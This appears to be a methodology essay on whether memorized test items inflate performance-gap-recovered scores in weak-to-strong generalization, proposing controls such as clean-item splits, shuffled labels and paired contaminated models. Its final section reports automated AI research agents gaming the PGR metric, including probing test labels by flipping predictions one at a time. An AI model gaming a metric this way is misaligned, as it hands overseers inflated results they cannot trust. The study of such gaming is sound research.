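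The dates make it unlikely that Pythia had memorized the answers. Its pretraining text, the Pile, dates from 2020, and the two preference datasets date from 2022. Pythia can't have read the preferences it was tested on, so its improvement must have come from something more general. OLMo's pretraining text is more recent, so the dates don't rule out exposure. Recall isn't needed to explain the overall pattern, because OLMo's students improved in much the same way as Pythia's, but it could still have added to OLMo's scores.

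Measuring clean PGR at each checkpoint would separate the two explanations. OLMo's pretraining data is public, so researchers could search it for the test items and find roughly when each one appeared in training. PGR should rise on both clean and exposed items if better features are responsible. If recall is responsible, accuracy on exposed items should jump after they appear in training, while clean PGR stays flat. Yao and colleagues plot student accuracy on all items together, which would make the two patterns look alike.

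## An open replication: controls that would separate recall from learning

EleutherAI's replication is a convenient basis for a controlled experiment because anyone can download its models and datasets. In the replication, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, and PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that allowed a useful comparison. However, the pretraining data of both models is private, so outsiders can't look up which test items it included.

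EleutherAI used low-rank finetuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Such a small correction may leave memorized answers more intact than full finetuning would, so a new experiment should test both methods.

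The standard training loss was a confidence loss that also gave the student's own rounded answers a weight of 0.5. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, though the average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). If the loss mainly preserves memorized answers, it should help more on exposed items than on clean ones.

EleutherAI compares the student's pretraining to a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence. The weak labels fit the supervisor's crude rules better than they fit the truth, but pretraining biases the student toward the truth. That prior could come from either memorized answers or an understanding of the subject.

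### When the ceiling barely beats the supervisor

EleutherAI dropped four datasets because of near-perfect scores: OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and three parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. If the supervisor, student and ceiling had AUCs of 0.9991, 0.9993 and 0.9995, PGR would be 0.5. Raising the student's AUC by 0.0002 would make PGR 1, and lowering it by the same amount would make PGR 0.

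Datasets with wider gaps have a milder form of this problem. Let D be the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and suppose each model's score has an independent sampling error of size e. For small errors, the standard error of PGR is approximately:

SE = (e/D) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

On a 1,000-item test with accuracies near 80%, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points. If PGR is 0.5, its standard error is about 0.08 for a gap of 20 points and 0.31 for a gap of 5 points. For a gap of 1 point, it is 1.5, which makes the score useless.

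The sampling error in PGR is usually smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent, because the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Researchers can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the test items and recalculating PGR. They should also repeat the finetuning with different random seeds, since resampling the test items doesn't measure variation between training runs.

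Near-perfect scores don't prove that the models memorized the test. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the base Llama 3 8B got only 45% of OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions right without finetuning. Meta flagged 21% of the questions as contaminated and estimated that contamination added 3 points to the score. Memorizing a fifth of the questions would not produce an AUC of 0.999.

A giveaway in the yes/no items is a more likely explanation, especially since the much smaller supervisor did equally well. For instance, correct and incorrect candidate answers might differ in formatting, or the training and test sets might share questions. To test this, researchers could take a word-counting classifier with no pretraining and train it on the same items. If it also scored almost perfectly, the models would not have needed recall or knowledge of science to get their scores.

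### Why PGR can exceed 100%

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports PGR above 1 in three of its four main comparisons. The supervisors, small chat models, wrote ten solutions to each math problem. The researchers trained the student on the problems where enough solutions agreed. They then had this student solve the discarded problems, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained a fresh copy of the large model on both sets.

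| Student and test | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, two-stage training | Ceiling | PGR, two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH-500 | 23.8% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH-500 | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 1.27 |

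Chance probably contributed to the highest PGR. The DeepSeek student beat its ceiling by only 11 of the 500 MATH problems, or 2.2 points. If the two scores had independent errors, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.5 points. The student's result was also the best from 13 two-stage settings, whose PGRs ranged from 0.73 to 1.27 on the same problems.

On a larger test of 5,000 problems, this student's PGR was 1.07. The researchers attribute the lower values on this test to the supervisor's lower score, which widened the gap in the denominator. But if the student had kept its original 2.2-point lead over the ceiling, the wider gap would have reduced PGR only to 1.20. Most of the decline came from that lead shrinking to 0.8 points, as we might expect after choosing the best of many settings.

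The students may also have had better training text than their ceilings. The students learned from step-by-step solutions written by chat models and filtered for consistency, while the ceilings learned from the datasets' own answers. In the paper's tests on SciQ and two other classification datasets, where models learn labels without worked solutions, the two-stage method never produced a PGR above 0.67. This fits the idea that the solutions helped the math students beat their ceilings, although the classification experiments also used different models.

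The student and the ceiling start as the same pretrained model, so contamination could push PGR above 1 only if it helped the student more than it helped the ceiling. For Llama 3 70B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* estimates that contamination had almost no effect on GSM8K or MATH. But Meta's search added up matching fragments from different places. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* found that such methods missed effects on both benchmarks that appeared when it counted only the longest match.

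Another result suggests that the GSM8K ceiling was not simply recalling final answers. When the researchers had models answer without any working, the ceiling's score fell from 80.4% to 30.9%. The student scored 13.6%, slightly less than its supervisor. A model that had memorized the final answers should not have needed the working, though the ceiling might have memorized whole solutions that it could reproduce only from the beginning.

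### Marking the test items

A rerun of EleutherAI's experiment would begin by sorting the test items into exposed and clean ones. The first two columns of figures below are Meta's estimates for several of the same datasets and the same student model, Llama 3 8B, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The last column is the estimated gain divided by the flagged share, which gives how much better the model did on flagged items than on clean ones.

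| Dataset | Flagged items | Estimated gain on the whole test | Lead on flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 points | 17.4 points |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 points | 15.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 points | 14.3 points |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 points | 4.2 points |
| SiQA | 63% | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |

HellaSwag and PIQA look like good places to start, though Meta's results for them may overstate recall because Meta chose the threshold for flagging items separately for each dataset, looking for the largest statistically significant gain. Choosing a threshold this way and then comparing PGR between flagged and unflagged items would partly select for the difference being measured. A rerun should fix the threshold before calculating PGR, or report results for several thresholds.

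HellaSwag and PIQA usually count the most probable completion as the model's answer, and this format may matter too. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* suggests that a model might assign the correct completion a higher probability if it has read a phrase from that completion in an unrelated document. That would improve the score without any memory of the question, but it might not help a yes/no classifier.

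The flagged share can also vary greatly between models and search methods. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag for Llama 2, close to the 8.4% Meta had reported. The figure for Llama 3 is about ten times as high. Differences in the training data and in the matching rules could each explain part of this increase.

#### If the pretraining data is open

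Researchers could replace Llama 3 with a student whose pretraining data they can search, such as OLMo. They would join each question to its correct answer and find the longest passage that also appears in a training document, ignoring matches shorter than eight tokens. The score would be the fraction of the item that this passage covers, so a 30-token match in a 40-token item would score 0.75. Counting only the longest match avoids adding up stock phrases from unrelated documents.

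*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* found a significant effect in 54 model-benchmark pairs with this method, compared with 33 to 37 for three alternatives. Requiring longer matches, or ignoring text that appeared only once, made the search miss contaminated items. The best threshold differed between models, but PGR must be computed on the same clean items for the supervisor, student and ceiling.

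Researchers should also check that the matching document contains the answer, since an item isn't exposed if only its question appears. An exact search will still miss reworded copies, and exposed items left in the clean group can inflate its PGR and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

#### If the pretraining data is closed

For Llama 3 and Qwen, outsiders would need behavioral tests, such as whether a model can complete a question from its opening words. The same test on newly written questions would give a false-alarm rate. If a model completed 5% of those, a similar rate on the benchmark questions would be no evidence of exposure. Questions it can't complete are best called "unflagged" rather than "clean", since such tests miss some memorized items. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* cites research that found detection ineffective without the training data.

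*ConStat* (2024) instead estimates how much better a model does on a benchmark than its performance on comparison questions would predict. The comparison questions are reworded versions of the originals, new questions of the same kind, or questions from a related benchmark. For InternLM-2-7B on ARC, the estimated excess was 3.4 points relative to new questions (p = 0.035) and a nonsignificant 0.9 points relative to reworded ones. Such estimates can help researchers choose a dataset, but they apply to a whole test, so they can't show which items to keep when calculating a clean PGR.

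### Comparing exposed and clean items

Once the items are sorted, researchers can report all three accuracies and PGR for each group. A higher PGR on exposed items would suggest recall, while similar PGRs would suggest that the student learned something that also works on clean items. If 96% of a 1,000-item test is exposed, as Meta's figure for BoolQ would imply, only 40 clean items remain. An accuracy of 80% on 40 items has a standard error of about 6 points, which could be larger than the gap between the weak and strong models' accuracies.

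A table of the supervisor's mistakes would show where the student's improvement came from. Suppose the supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes/no items right and makes the same proportion of mistakes on exposed and clean items. Two students each correct 160 of its mistakes:

| | Corrected on exposed items | Corrected on clean items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 88 of 320 (28%) | 160 of 400 |
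| Student B | 32 of 80 (40%) | 128 of 320 (40%) | 160 of 400 |

Student A's pattern suggests recall, while student B corrects the supervisor's mistakes at the same rate whether or not it has seen the question. The table also needs to include the items the supervisor got right. If student A gets 88 of the 480 clean items that the supervisor answered correctly wrong, these losses cancel its gains and its clean PGR is 0.

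Exposed items could still be easier for reasons other than recall. EleutherAI's experiment allows an easy check because it uses two versions of SciQ, one of which includes a supporting passage with each question. When the supervisor can read the answer in the passage, remembering it should give the student less of an advantage. If recall explains the student's better performance on exposed items, the difference between exposed and unexposed items should therefore shrink when the passage is included. If the difference stays the same, that would suggest something else makes the exposed questions easier. This check isn't decisive, because a passage might also help more with some kinds of question than with others.

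### Students with little or no supervision

Researchers should also test Llama 3 8B by prompting it before they train it on weak labels. If it already does well on exposed items and poorly on clean ones, the finetuned student's lead over its weak supervisor probably includes recalled answers. High accuracy on both groups would suggest that the model already knows the material. If accuracy on clean items rises after finetuning, that would be evidence that the weak labels helped, though they may only have taught the model the answer format.

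A poor prompt would exaggerate what finetuning achieved, so researchers should try several prompts and choose among them using separate items. Wen and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, with a prompt that Anthropic had optimized for its pretrained models.

For the next control, researchers would shuffle the weak labels across training items. The student would get the same set of labels, but they would contain no information about the questions. This is the weak-to-strong counterpart of training with random rewards.

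The average score of several students trained on shuffled labels could be misleading. With 10,000 labels, agreement with stored answers typically falls within about half a percentage point of 50%. In the one-weight model, agreement of 50.5% produces a weight of only 0.02, which is enough to make the student choose every stored answer. Agreement of 49.5% makes it choose the opposite every time. Accuracy on exposed items would then be 100% in some runs and 0% in others, for an average of 50%.

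A real student has many more weights and would show a less extreme pattern, so researchers should look at each run separately. Scores far above 50% in some runs and far below it in others, but only on exposed items, would suggest recall. The same spread on clean items would suggest that the student was using subject knowledge, and that which output it treated as "correct" was determined by chance.

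Shuffling only some of the labels avoids this ambiguity. If the weak labels are 70% accurate, shuffling half of them reduces accuracy to about 60% on a balanced dataset, and the student can still learn from them which output means "correct". If the student's accuracy then holds steady on exposed items but falls on clean ones, that would indicate that it needs good labels mainly for questions it hasn't memorized. If both stay high, the student probably knows the subject well enough to need little from the labels.

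### New questions and matched students

Researchers could avoid searching old training data by testing all three finetuned models on newly written questions, provided that nobody published the questions before the models finished pretraining. To keep the difficulty similar, they should follow the original dataset's procedure as closely as possible, which for SciQ would mean using crowd workers and science textbooks again. Reworded questions and changed facts could supplement this test but not replace it.

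Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60%, 72% and 80% on the original test, for a PGR of 0.60. On new questions they score 58%, 62% and 72%, for a PGR of 0.29. The supervisor's score has moved a fifth of the way towards 50%. If the new questions were only harder, and moved the other scores by the same fraction, the student would score 67.6% and the ceiling 74%, and PGR would still be 0.60. The student's score fell much further than that, as we would expect if it had lost the benefit of memorized answers.

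Difficulty may not affect all models equally, though. The new questions might need a skill that only the ceiling model learned from true labels. A similar model that had seen neither set could help show whether the two sets are equally difficult. Sample size is another problem, because with 1,000 questions in each set and independent errors, the difference between 0.60 and 0.29 is only about two standard errors.

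The strongest control is to pretrain two students on the same data, except that one student's data also includes the test items and their answers. Both should have the same supervisor, but each needs its own ceiling. If the student that saw the test items has a higher PGR on them, the difference measures inflation directly. If both have a similar positive PGR, memorizing those items isn't needed to explain the result.

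Researchers may not need to pretrain new models for a first attempt. The Hubble models come in pairs, one trained with planted HellaSwag and PIQA items and one without. An unplanted 1-billion-parameter model could supervise both members of an 8-billion-parameter pair. Because Wei and colleagues randomized the number of copies of each item, researchers could also see how PGR changes with repetition.

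This experiment would still cover only one route to contamination. Because the planted items were exact copies, the experiment wouldn't measure the effect of paraphrases. Hubble models may also be worse than Llama 3 8B at using a stored answer in a yes/no test. A single pair of models can also differ by chance, and repeating the pretraining enough times to measure that variation would be expensive.

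### Automated researchers that optimize PGR

Wen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents shows why these controls matter when PGR becomes a target. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method for chat preferences also reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger commercial model.

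Wen and colleagues do not describe how they ruled out memorization as a way to solve their datasets, and do not report clean PGR. The math task was to judge whether solutions to public problems, including problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, were correct. A student that remembered a problem's final answer could check a solution without following the reasoning. This is a realistic concern because earlier Qwen models could complete some AIME 2024 problems from partial text, although that doesn't show that Qwen3-4B-Base had memorized the problems in the experiment.

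One of the agents' methods could increase the effect of any recalled answers. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences by estimating when the weak labels were unreliable and relying more on the base model's own judgment in those cases. This is a sensible way to use the model's knowledge, but it would also favor a memorized preference over a wrong label.

The agents also raised PGR in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose.

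Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Recall would be harder to detect, because a method that benefits from it can look like ordinary training code. Testing the agents' methods on new datasets, as Wen and colleagues recommend, would catch recall only if the student had not also memorized their answers.
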